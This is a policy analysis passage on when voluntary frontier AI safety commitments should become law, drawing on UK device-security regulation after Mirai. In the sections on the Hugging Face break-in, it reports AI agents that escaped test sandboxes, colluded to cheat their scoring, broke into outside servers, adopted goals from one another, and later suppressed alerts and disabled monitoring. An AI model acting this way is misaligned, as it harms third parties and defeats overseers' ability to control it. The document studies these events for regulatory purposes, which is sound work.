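The results on protecting model weights are the most worrying. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Wang and colleagues looked for cybersecurity practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each showed evidence of two of the three, and only Anthropic described an insider threat programme. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual companies' scores fit only the lower figure.

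The eleven companies that scored zero may still protect their model weights. Describing their defences in full would help attackers, so silence may be prudent. The Future of Life Institute did not try to assess how much companies invest in protecting weights, because companies rarely disclose it. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping attackers much.

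Information sharing between companies is almost as hard to verify. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed, through the Frontier Model Forum, to tell one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had shared such information, but it did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they had reported.

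The newest commitments include some steps that outsiders can observe and others that they cannot. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord's text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

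The accord had no deadlines at first, but the six companies have since agreed to some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

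In January, anyone will be able to check whether six roadmaps exist. A company can also name its auditor, though Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Unless the companies publish their internal standards, outsiders will learn only that the companies say they have them.

### Choosing a trigger for a handful of companies

AI developers have adopted voluntary commitments at a much higher rate than device manufacturers. Seven of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* signed the Seoul commitments, whereas only 1.8% of UK device manufacturers had pledged to follow the British code by 2021. Five of the nine AI companies (56%) have published a framework. The nearest equivalent for devices is a public vulnerability disclosure policy, which 18.9% of manufacturers had in 2020. However, the AI figures cover a few large, closely watched companies, while the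 device figures include many small, little-known firms.

A percentage is also a poor trigger for an industry this small. One company joining or leaving a group of nine changes the rate by eleven points. More importantly, a botnet needs thousands of insecure cameras, but a single model could help somebody make a biological weapon, even if the other eight companies had kept their commitments. A legislator would do better to name the companies covered, or set a threshold for covering them, and then count failures.

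For commitments to publish something, one missing document should be enough to trigger binding rules once a reasonable grace period has passed. A year would be generous for a company that has already promised to write a framework. Mistral and Z.ai have both taken longer than that, so they would already have met this trigger if they count as frontier developers. Whether they do is debatable, because the institute chose companies to cover North America, Europe and Asia rather than just taking the nine most capable.

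Deciding which breaches justify a statute takes more judgement. A report that arrives three weeks late is weak grounds if the company never promised a date. A second late report from the same company would be stronger evidence, as would a missing report that the company failed to publish within, say, 30 days of a complaint. A single breach should be enough if a company releases a model that has crossed one of the company's own thresholds and lacks the promised safeguards.

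The evidence that companies are rewriting their commitments already supports action. Four of the five companies with frameworks in the *AI Safety Index* have weakened the promise that would burden them most, and some gave their competitors' behaviour as a reason. More time is unlikely to solve that problem, since each company is waiting for assurances about the others. Legislators can no longer assume that the promise will still be in place when a model reaches the threshold, though this doesn't mean a law should restore the original wording, which may have been too rigid.

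Outsiders cannot calculate a compliance rate for commitments to protect model weights or share secret information, so that rate cannot be used to decide when those commitments should become binding. Waiting for proof of failure would in practice mean waiting for a theft. Binding rules should instead be triggered when developers miss a deadline for giving a regulator, or another trusted outsider, enough evidence to check compliance. The first binding rule would require developers to provide that evidence, and a legislator can justify this requirement without knowing whether any company's security is poor.

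## Deciding whether market pressure could do the job instead

Poor compliance with a voluntary code is not enough to justify a law, because companies may still improve if customers, investors or insurers demand it. A law would then add costs for little gain. Before legislating on devices, the British government therefore had to explain why the market would not reward better security. DCMS gave three reasons in its 2021 assessment: insecure products harmed people outside the sale, buyers could not tell which products were secure, and manufacturers gained little from making their products secure. Economists call these market failures, where ordinary buying and selling leaves society worse off than it could be.

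### Why the market did not reward secure devices

Botnets show how the costs of insecure devices fall on outsiders. DCMS cites an estimate by University of California researchers that the 2016 attack on Dyn cost the owners of the hijacked devices about $115,000 in electricity and bandwidth. That is little more than a dollar per device if Dyn was right that the attack used around 100,000 of them. Dyn fared much worse. About 8% of the web domains that relied on its services stopped using them after the attack, so the market penalised the victim rather than the companies that had made the hijacked devices.

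Buyers also cannot tell how secure a product is. In 2020, 69% of Which? members said they expected a smart appliance to last as long as an ordinary one, or about eleven years for a fridge. Samsung told Which? it would provide updates for at least two years, while Miele committed to ten. A shopper comparing the two brands would have had no way of knowing how long each would provide updates.

Many shoppers do not think to ask about security because they expect devices to have it. DCMS commissioned a survey of 6,482 consumers in January 2019, and 49% ranked security among the four most important things to know when buying a smart device. Of the 3,317 who did not, 72% said this was because they expected security to be built in. That is about 2,400 people, or 37% of the whole sample. A manufacturer that spends money on security gains nothing from customers who assume every competitor has done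 the same.

Securing a device is expensive. A manufacturer may have to hire specialists, redesign hardware and provide updates for years, and a competitor may launch first and take the customers. In 2019, consultants at the security company F-Secure found a way to pick a smart lock electronically. The manufacturer could not update the lock, so owners could protect themselves only by replacing it. Designing the lock to accept updates would have cost the manufacturer money, and few buyers would have chosen it because it could be updated.

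Better information might solve the problem if buyers' ignorance were its only cause. Researchers at University College London asked 3,000 people to choose between hypothetical devices, some with security labels. With the most effective labels, participants would pay an average of 34% more for a more secure camera and 19% more for a more secure television. In *Ask the Experts*, Emami-Naeini, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) designed a label with the help of 22 specialists and showed it to 15 device owners, all of whom understood its main part. These results suggest that a label can inform people, but they are weaker evidence that it would change what people buy, because nobody in either study was spending their own money on a device.

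### Why Britain dropped the security label

DCMS's *Mandating security requirements for consumer 'IoT' products* (2019) proposed that every device on sale carry a label showing whether it met the top three guidelines of the code. This was the government's first choice. Shops could still sell a device that failed, as long as it was labelled as failing. DCMS put the net benefit of labelling at £361.9m over ten years, far below the £2,052.4m it estimated for banning devices that failed. Its preference for the label is easier to understand given that the estimate for the ban did not yet include manufacturers' costs of changing their products, which DCMS expected to be significant.

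In the consultation that followed, respondents pointed out that a label would leave insecure products on sale. Many accepted positive labels but not negative ones, which might lead retailers to refuse a product or push buyers towards unlabelled imports. Others doubted that a printed label could stay accurate as new flaws were discovered.

In January 2020 the UK government concluded that consumers should not have to assess the security of what they buy. It also shelved a voluntary version of the label, partly because manufacturers might be unwilling to label their products as insecure and retailers would struggle to check the claims. It chose instead to develop mandatory minimum requirements for every product.

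DCMS still costed both labels in 2021, alongside the baseline. The figures cover ten years.

| Option | Costs | Benefits | Net benefit | Range of net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | £24.6m | £28.3m | £3.7m | −£28.4m to £140.1m |
| Mandatory label | £142.5m | £1,197.5m | £1,055.0m | −£446.3m to £6,435.2m |
| Mandatory baseline | £212m | £7,019.5m | £6,807.5m | £379.4m to £16,431.5m |

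The voluntary label did badly in DCMS's analysis because DCMS expected only companies that already complied to use it. DCMS assumed that 1.8% of new products would carry a positive label and that the label would influence 10% of buyers in the first year of benefits. Multiplying the two gives 0.18% of purchases. DCMS took the 10% from research on food labels and raised it to 19% by the tenth year.

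The estimated gap between the mandatory label and the baseline is probably too wide. DCMS expected 90% of manufacturers to earn a positive label from 2025, since few would want to display a negative one. Yet it counted a benefit only when the label persuaded a buyer to choose a more secure product. If 90% of manufacturers met the requirements, most buyers would get a secure device even if they never read the label.

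A better argument for the baseline is that a label cannot protect anyone but the buyer. Someone who reads a negative label may still buy the camera because it is cheap, and the victims of a botnet that takes over the camera have no say in that choice. The baseline was also the only option DCMS expected to be worthwhile even in its worst case.

### How reliable the £6.8 billion was

To estimate the benefits of the baseline, DCMS assumed that a compliant device would be 50% less likely to suffer an attack. If benefits rise and fall in proportion to that percentage, it is easy to work out how small the reduction could be before the law stopped paying for itself:

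50% × (£212m ÷ £7,019.5m) ≈ 1.5%

A law that prevented one attack in every 66 would have covered its costs. In DCMS's worst case, which assumed a 20% reduction in attacks, higher costs and lower benefits, the law would have had to prevent about 12% of attacks to break even. On these numbers, the government did not need to know whether the true reduction was 30% or 70%.

The 50% figure is still weak, because no data supported it. The NCSC told DCMS that there was no quantifiable evidence on crime involving consumer devices. Owners miss many attacks and so do not report them, and an attacker who logs in with a default password looks the same as the owner logging in. The NCSC judged the estimate reasonable, but it had helped to write the code.

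A less obvious assumption, about how often devices are attacked, matters even more. DCMS divided the number of cyber crimes in the Crime Survey for England and Wales, nearly three million in 2019, by the number of connected devices, which gave a 4.4% chance of attack per device. But the survey does not record whether an insecure device made the crime possible, and its count includes online fraud, much of which may have nothing to do with device security. If devices were responsible for less than about 3% of the crimes that DCMS attributed to them, the law would not have covered its costs even if it had halved the crimes they did cause.

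Other errors make the estimated benefits too low. The survey misses attacks that the victim never noticed. The estimate also counts only savings to the people and businesses that use the devices, so it leaves out the harm that botnets do to everybody else, which was one of the main reasons for legislating.

When DCMS assessed the detailed regulations in 2023, it left the benefits out of its calculation. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's cost estimates, had criticised the lack of evidence for the assumed reduction in attacks. Removing the benefits cut the net value from £6,807.5m to −£193.2m. DCMS relied instead on a fuller version of its break-even test, and the number of incidents the law would have to prevent rose significantly, so the 1.5% holds only for the 2021 figures. The committee considered the new approach more robust, and the regulations went ahead.

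A break-even test suits AI better than an estimate of benefits, since nobody has reliable data on how often a frontier model will contribute to a disaster. As an illustration, a rule that cost developers £100m a year would break even if it reduced the yearly chance of a £100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Legislators would still have to judge whether the rule could do that, but they would be debating the right question. They could also see which rules are cheap enough to be justified by a modest effect.

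### The same failures in frontier AI

Harm to outsiders is at least as serious a problem for AI as for devices. If a model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, most of the victims will never have paid for the model, and other customers will find it as useful as before. The developer does have more to fear than a camera maker, though, because investigators may be able to trace the misuse of a model to a single company, whereas a botnet can contain cameras from many manufacturers, none of which caused the attack alone.

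Customers can judge a model's speed, accuracy and price by using it, but they cannot see how well the developer protects its weights or whether it ran every test in its safety framework. The leading developers publish long reports on their models, which give customers more to read than camera buyers had, but the developers write those reports themselves.

More information would probably affect buying decisions less for AI models than for devices. A secure camera protects its owner as well as strangers, so an informed buyer has a selfish reason to pay for it. An ordinary customer gains very little from a safeguard against biological weapons and may notice it only when the model refuses a legitimate question about microbiology, so even perfectly informed customers might prefer the less careful developer.

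DCMS blamed competition to launch first for some of the poor security in devices, and people inside the AI companies describe a similar pressure. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The signatories are not neutral, since a slowdown might protect their employers' lead. But four of the companies have weakened or dropped promises to pause, which is consistent with the pressure the statement describes.

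### The case for customers, insurers and courts

Market pressure may still achieve more in AI than in devices. Frontier developers are few and well known. A company selling unbranded cameras through an online marketplace can change its name after a scandal, but OpenAI or Google could hardly do so. Investors will also want to know about risks that could destroy a company's value. OpenAI restricted its Astra model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities, which shows that a developer will sometimes give up sales for safety, its reputation or both.

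Many of the developers' customers are businesses, which have lawyers and security staff. Unlike someone buying a camera, a bank can send a developer a list of questions and either write the answers into a contract or, if it dislikes them, go elsewhere. This pressure should work well for risks to the bank itself, such as leaked data or unreliable answers. It is less clear why a bank would pay extra to protect strangers from a pathogen made with AI help.

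Companies can be slow to adopt even practices that benefit them. DCMS cites an American survey in which 54% of companies said policies for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities had reduced their marketing and development costs. Yet fewer than one in five device makers had a disclosure policy in 2020. Some may not have known about the savings, and others may have been too small to achieve them. Frontier developers are better informed, so this problem should be milder for them.

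Insurers could do some of a regulator's work by charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them. To do so they need an agreed standard to check companies against and records of past losses, which don't exist for catastrophes that have never happened. According to *How the Proposed UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Can Unlock Growth* (2025), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, even Britain's market for insurance against cyberattacks, a much more familiar risk than AI, is underdeveloped because data on risks are fragmented, premiums are high and common security standards are lacking. ITIF expects a new law to help the market grow. If that is right, insurance may depend on binding standards rather than replace them.

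Liability is the most promising alternative because it can make a developer pay for harm to people who were never its customers. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to prevent the harm, and it can choose the cheapest way to do so instead of waiting for a regulator to prescribe one. But victims have to prove that the model caused their loss, which may be hard if the person who misused it also used textbooks and other software. Courts also cannot collect more than the developer and its insurers can pay, so liability gives developers too little incentive to prevent disasters that would bankrupt them. It should work better for smaller and more frequent harms, where legislators could reasonably leave more to the courts.

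### Antitrust law and joint promises

If no company wants to slow down alone, several could promise to do so together, but in the United States that may be illegal. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors not to compete, and both the government and customers can sue over them.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to Huamani, they argue that the companies made an illegal agreement and that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth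 less.

The claim may fail. Three executives agreeing in public with a rival's essay is much weaker evidence of a deal than a signed contract, and the essay asked for the government's help. But a company's lawyers may advise against a joint promise even if they don't expect to lose. The suit also shows some customers demanding faster progress and treating restraint as a loss, whereas the usual hope is that market pressure will push companies toward safety.

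Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated, or at least enabled, discussions between the companies, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said work on safety need not wait for a waiver. Instead of granting a waiver, regulators could publish guidance on which kinds of cooperation they consider lawful.

Guidance might well be enough for some kinds of cooperation. Companies that share test methods or warn one another about an attack are not restricting what they sell, and regulators could say so clearly. A promise to delay new models, however, directly limits what customers can buy. Guidance also covers only how regulators intend to act, and it would not stop subscribers from suing. A waiver would give more protection only if it also bound the courts, and a broad one could protect agreements that have little to do with safety.

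The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress, the White House or a government agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But a company that slows down alone may lose customers, and companies that agree to slow down together may be sued. A binding rule avoids both problems, because each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its competitors.

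### Signs that market pressure is working

A legislator who prefers to give the market more time should decide in advance what would count as success. Several developments would be good evidence, and outsiders could observe most of them:

- Large customers refuse to buy from a developer because it lacks a safety framework or has not published a report on a model, and they say so publicly.
- Contracts require safeguards that protect outsiders, such as strong security for model weights, as well as safeguards for the customer's own data.
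- Insurers sell developers substantial cover for harm to third parties and charge less to those that pass an independent inspection.
- A developer delays a model on safety grounds while a competitor sells something similar, and it keeps most of its customers.
- Companies strengthen their promises to pause, or restore those they dropped, while competition remains intense.

The last two matter most, because they show whether the market rewards a company for protecting people who are not its customers. So far, the evidence on promises to pause suggests that it does not. A single contract or delayed release would not change that, but the same behaviour from several developers over a year or two would be a serious argument against legislating further.

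Improvements are harder to attribute to market pressure when a law is on its way, as it was when device makers improved their disclosure policies. The fairest test for AI developers is therefore a practice that the law does not yet require. Rewarding outsiders who find flaws would be a good choice where it is still voluntary, since companies did badly on this commitment in the study by Wang and colleagues. If the same companies were scored again with the same indicators, a large rise would suggest that market pressure can do more than it did for devices.

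## Deciding whether to wait for a serious incident

A legislator who cannot tell whether the market will improve matters may prefer to wait for a serious incident, which proves that the danger is real and may show which practice to change. Device security took this course. All the binding device rules took effect after the Mirai attacks of 2016, but only years later, and the damage from an AI incident might be much harder to undo.

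### The Mirai attacks

Mirai was malicious software that looked for cameras, routers and similar devices on the internet and tried to log in with common factory passwords. When a password worked, the device joined the botnet and began searching for others. In September 2016 attackers used it against a security blogger's website and the hosting company OVH, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. The software became public at the end of that month, which let other people build their own botnets.

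On 21 October 2016 a Mirai attack overwhelmed Dyn, which ran part of the system that turns website names into the numerical addresses computers use to find them. The websites that relied on Dyn still worked, but many people could not reach them. The affected sites included Twitter, Reddit and Spotify, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Dyn: IoT-Based DDoS Launched by Just 100K Endpoints*.

Some accounts of Mirai mention 100,000 devices and others 600,000, because they count different things. Dyn estimated that 100,000 devices took part in the attack on its systems. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) covers all infected devices over seven months. It reports that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000, and peaked at 600,000 in late November, about a month after the attack on Dyn. By February 2017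 the number had fallen to about 100,000. The attackers therefore needed only part of the botnet to take Dyn down.

Dyn first said the attack came from "tens of millions" of internet addresses, at least a hundred times its later estimate. Quartz explains that when Dyn's servers stopped answering, other servers automatically repeated their requests, and this legitimate traffic was hard to tell apart from the attack. A legislator acting that week would have greatly overestimated the botnet's size. The remedy would have been the same, though, because a ban on default passwords makes sense whether attackers have hijacked thousands of devices or millions.

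### Seven and a half years to a British rule

The table counts from the attack on Dyn to the main steps that followed.

| Step | Date | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Britain publishes its voluntary code | 14 October 2018 | 2 years |
| California's law takes effect | 1 January 2020 | 3 years 2 months |
| Britain passes the PSTI Act | 6 December 2022 | 6 years 1 month |
| Britain's PSTI regime takes effect | 29 April 2024 | 7 years 6 months |
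| EU radio-equipment rules apply | 1 August 2025 | 8 years 9 months |
| Australia's rules take effect | 4 March 2026 | 9 years 4 months |

These intervals do not prove that Mirai caused the laws. The British strategy for making products "secure by default" came out within six weeks of the attack, so officials had probably been working on it before Dyn went down.

Gathering evidence explains at most part of the British delay. The government announced in January 2020 that it would legislate, three years and three months after the attack. Writing the law, passing it and giving companies time to prepare took another four years and three months. A government that wants to respond faster to an incident could save most of that second period by drafting the law beforehand.

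### What Mirai gave legislators

Mirai exposed a specific cause, the guessable factory password. This made the remedy clear, and manufacturers could apply it to every new product without further research. The attack also interrupted services that millions of people used, which made an obscure subject much easier to explain to politicians. Outsiders could establish all this by watching the traffic from infected devices, without the manufacturers' help.

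The Mirai attack did less to support the rest of Britain's law, because it did not depend on manufacturers lacking a vulnerability disclosure policy or failing to say how long they would provide updates. Britain made the policy and the update statement compulsory anyway, because experts advised it and compliance was low. Even for devices, legislators did not wait for a separate disaster to justify each requirement.

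### The break-in at Hugging Face

The closest AI counterpart to the attack on Dyn happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and it had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their abilities accurately. The models were working as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. Their test environments were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but some of the agents got out. Without any human telling them to, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and into parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

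The non-profits METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common purpose in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system.

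The known damage was limited. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also gained access to five customer datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

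OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. It later paused some training, delayed its Astra model and published a long technical report. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office reported in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that a coalition of 15 states had demanded more information. Alabama issued a subpoena.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, less than four months after the company's disclosure. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

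Bonta's suit relies on California's general law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, a legal claim over harm to a whole community, so he did not need a law written for AI. KQED reported that the state's frontier AI statute did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation.

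The fines could be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, though it might find many more violations by counting each misled customer. The court orders matter more because they could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

A successful suit would give some force to voluntary promises, since a company could be held liable for describing its safety practices inaccurately. Companies might also respond by promising less. Several developers have already weakened their safety frameworks, and their lawyers would have a new reason to recommend vague wording. A statute that sets the requirement itself avoids this problem because it applies whether or not a company promises anything.

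### An incident with several causes

Mirai led to a one-line rule about passwords. It is much harder to write an equivalent for the Hugging Face break-in. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company identifies four patterns in the models' behaviour that contributed:

- The models cheated to get higher scores, and training had sometimes rewarded them for it.
- They kept trying when a task appeared impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident.
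- They communicated with other agents when they were supposed to work alone.
- They adopted goals from one another, even when their own reasoning had raised doubts about what they were doing.

People and software contributed too. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it applies to its public products, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in the software around them. Staff also missed warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

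One possible simple rule from this list is to require developers to monitor models in internal tests as closely as models that the public uses. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It also found that adding the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

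That is a useful lead, but it is weaker than the case for banning default passwords. OpenAI produced both results after it knew what had gone wrong. METR and Redwood could not check them because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and planned repairs. Almost all the data they analysed came from one week, 7 to 13 July. They depended on OpenAI for about 1,300 records of what the agents had done, whereas researchers could study Mirai without asking camera makers.

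Monitoring may also become less effective as models improve. Boone notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research that found more capable models harder to supervise. Requiring a unique password will probably still be sensible in ten years, but legislators cannot assume that about a particular way to monitor a model, so a rule should specify what monitoring must achieve and leave the method open.

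### How much evidence a rule needs

People still disagree after the Hugging Face break-in about how much proof a government needs before it regulates AI. One side wants evidence of marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds to that of existing technology. For example, a model that provides instructions for making a poison adds little risk if the same instructions are in a library book. Rules based on the total risk could burden AI developers without making anyone safer.

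Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. They also called for research on the marginal risk of each kind of harm. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further, writing that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks.

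Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that such a standard can prevent the evidence from ever appearing, because companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. The paper's example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. The paper also points out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more research to delay regulation for years.

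Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules quickly, since those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, third-party risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

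The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Bommasani and colleagues applied their high standard only to highly committal policies, and a requirement to register a model hardly counts as one. They also supported incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that they gave regulators no particular role in either. Casado's version of the standard leaves much less room for agreement, because even a new reporting duty would depart from existing regulation.

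Casper and colleagues make their case look easier than it is. They call the downside of registration "practically negligible". That may be true of a form, but a full assessment by outsiders takes up the time of scarce specialists. The history of tobacco shows that companies can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that everyone who makes the demand is wrong. The complaint that the 2024 article did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors has a similar weakness. Readers should have known about those ties, but the ties don't determine whether the argument for measuring marginal risk is sound.

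The events of 2026 support Casper and colleagues on the main point. According to California's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If that is correct, anyone who relied on public evidence would have missed about two-thirds of them. The others came to light because a state used its legal powers after another company had been hacked.

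Marginal risk is also a poor measure for this kind of accident. It works best when someone already intends to do harm, because researchers can compare what that person could achieve with and without AI. Nobody at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face. Without the models there would have been no attack, so all the harm was additional.

### Triggers that come before the harm

Legislators can avoid both acting on speculation and waiting for a disaster by naming an earlier sign of danger that would trigger a binding rule.

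A dangerous capability is the earliest sign that anyone can measure. Since the break-in, OpenAI has adopted an internal rule based on capability. It now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. For models in the stronger Astra class, the rule covers all work with tools. A legislator could not copy this rule directly, because a regulator cannot tell whether another company's model is as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol without a shared test. A law with a capability trigger also has to require safe testing conditions, because OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation of their capabilities.

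Near misses are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. METR had documented dozens of them across all the major AI companies before the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such events systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

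It would be better to make a rule binding after a specific kind of event than after a set number of near misses. If the threshold were ten near misses, the company that looked hardest for problems would reach it first, and its competitors would learn not to look. The trigger could instead be an AI agent gaining access, without permission, to a computer system outside the company that runs it. OpenAI's agents did this in July, and Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing. Three developers would therefore have met the condition within a few weeks.

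A failed safeguard can give even more warning. Developers already name the protections they rely on, so a regulator can ask whether a model has got past one of them, even if no harm followed. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. If a law had treated that unauthorized access as a trigger, and OpenAI had promptly reported it to a regulator, the company would have had to act while the problem was still inside its own systems. The trigger would not have worked without the report, because outsiders could not have seen the failure.

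Any of these signs can be the condition in an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition arises. Companies' safety frameworks already contain such commitments, but the companies can rewrite them. A legislature can write one into law by passing a duty that takes effect only when a regulator confirms that the condition has been met. Most of the argument about the rule then takes place before anyone is under pressure.

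The EU tried something similar with devices by including dormant requirements in its Radio Equipment Directive. After the European Commission activated them, companies had almost four years to comply. Passing a rule in advance saves little time unless the law also limits how long companies have to prepare.

### When waiting is too dangerous

The argument against waiting is that rules could take years to follow an incident, and some of the harm could be permanent. If a serious AI incident happened in December 2026 and the response took as long as it did for consumer devices, rules would take effect in early 2030 at California's pace and in mid-2034 at Britain's. By then, a stolen model would have been circulating for years, and new rules could not undo deaths from an engineered pathogen.

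The damage from Mirai was much easier to recover from. The number of infected devices fell from 600,000 to about 100,000 in roughly three months, before any of the new device laws existed. Although other botnets followed, the people and companies affected could mostly recover. Britain's slow response was harmful, but a later response could still do some good.

The seven-and-a-half-year figure exaggerates the problem, however, because governments can move faster. California had a device law in force in less than half that time, and its frontier AI law followed the first voluntary commitments even sooner. But even two years is a long time in AI. In August 2026 OpenAI expected that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face. By the time a law was in place, dozens of developers might be able to repeat the incident.

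This is a good argument against waiting for the first catastrophe, but legislators cannot tell from it which rule to pass. People can imagine an irreversible disaster for almost any technology, and a legislator who acted on every such scenario would ban a great deal for no benefit.

Opponents of early regulation add that the first rules often address the wrong practice. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, argued similarly when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier frontier AI bill, writing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A bad rule can also use up the political will for a better one, and companies that have paid to comply may resist changing it.

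The Hugging Face break-in gives this objection some support. Many early voluntary commitments concentrated on testing models before public release, but the model mainly responsible for the break-in was never meant for release, and it escaped during a test. California's reporting rule, written only a year earlier, did not cover the event either. However, the danger came from a leading developer's large, advanced model, the kind SB 1047 targeted, and not from the smaller models that concerned Newsom.

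Early rules can still be better than none even if they miss an incident. A reporting duty with a gap still brings in other reports, and legislators can close the gap once they know about it. Making a mistaken practice compulsory is more harmful, because every company then has to follow it. Britain ran little risk of this when it banned default passwords, since nobody had a good reason to keep them. A law that prescribed one method of monitoring AI models would be far riskier, because those methods may quickly stop working.

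Whether legislators should wait for a serious incident therefore depends on the rule. Duties to keep records, disclose failures and let outsiders check safeguards are fairly cheap, easy to correct and likely to show what the next rule should cover, so legislators have no good reason to wait before passing them. Limits on training or releasing a model cost much more if they prove mistaken, so they are better suited to a dormant duty that takes effect only after a trigger, such as a dangerous capability combined with a failed safeguard. The statute should specify who confirms the trigger and how soon the duty begins, perhaps within 90 days, and let the regulator lift the limit when the developer shows that it has fixed the safeguard.

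## Choosing which parts of a code to make binding first

Legislators who decide to act must still choose how much of a voluntary code to turn into law. Britain chose three of the thirteen guidelines in its device security code, and the final rules are much narrower than those three.

### Why the top three came first

The NCSC explained the choice in a statement that DCMS included in its 2021 assessment. It judged that the top three guidelines would "make the most fundamental difference" to the vulnerability of devices in the UK. It also considered them proportionate to the threat and applicable to every device the law would cover. Legislators could apply the same tests to any voluntary code.

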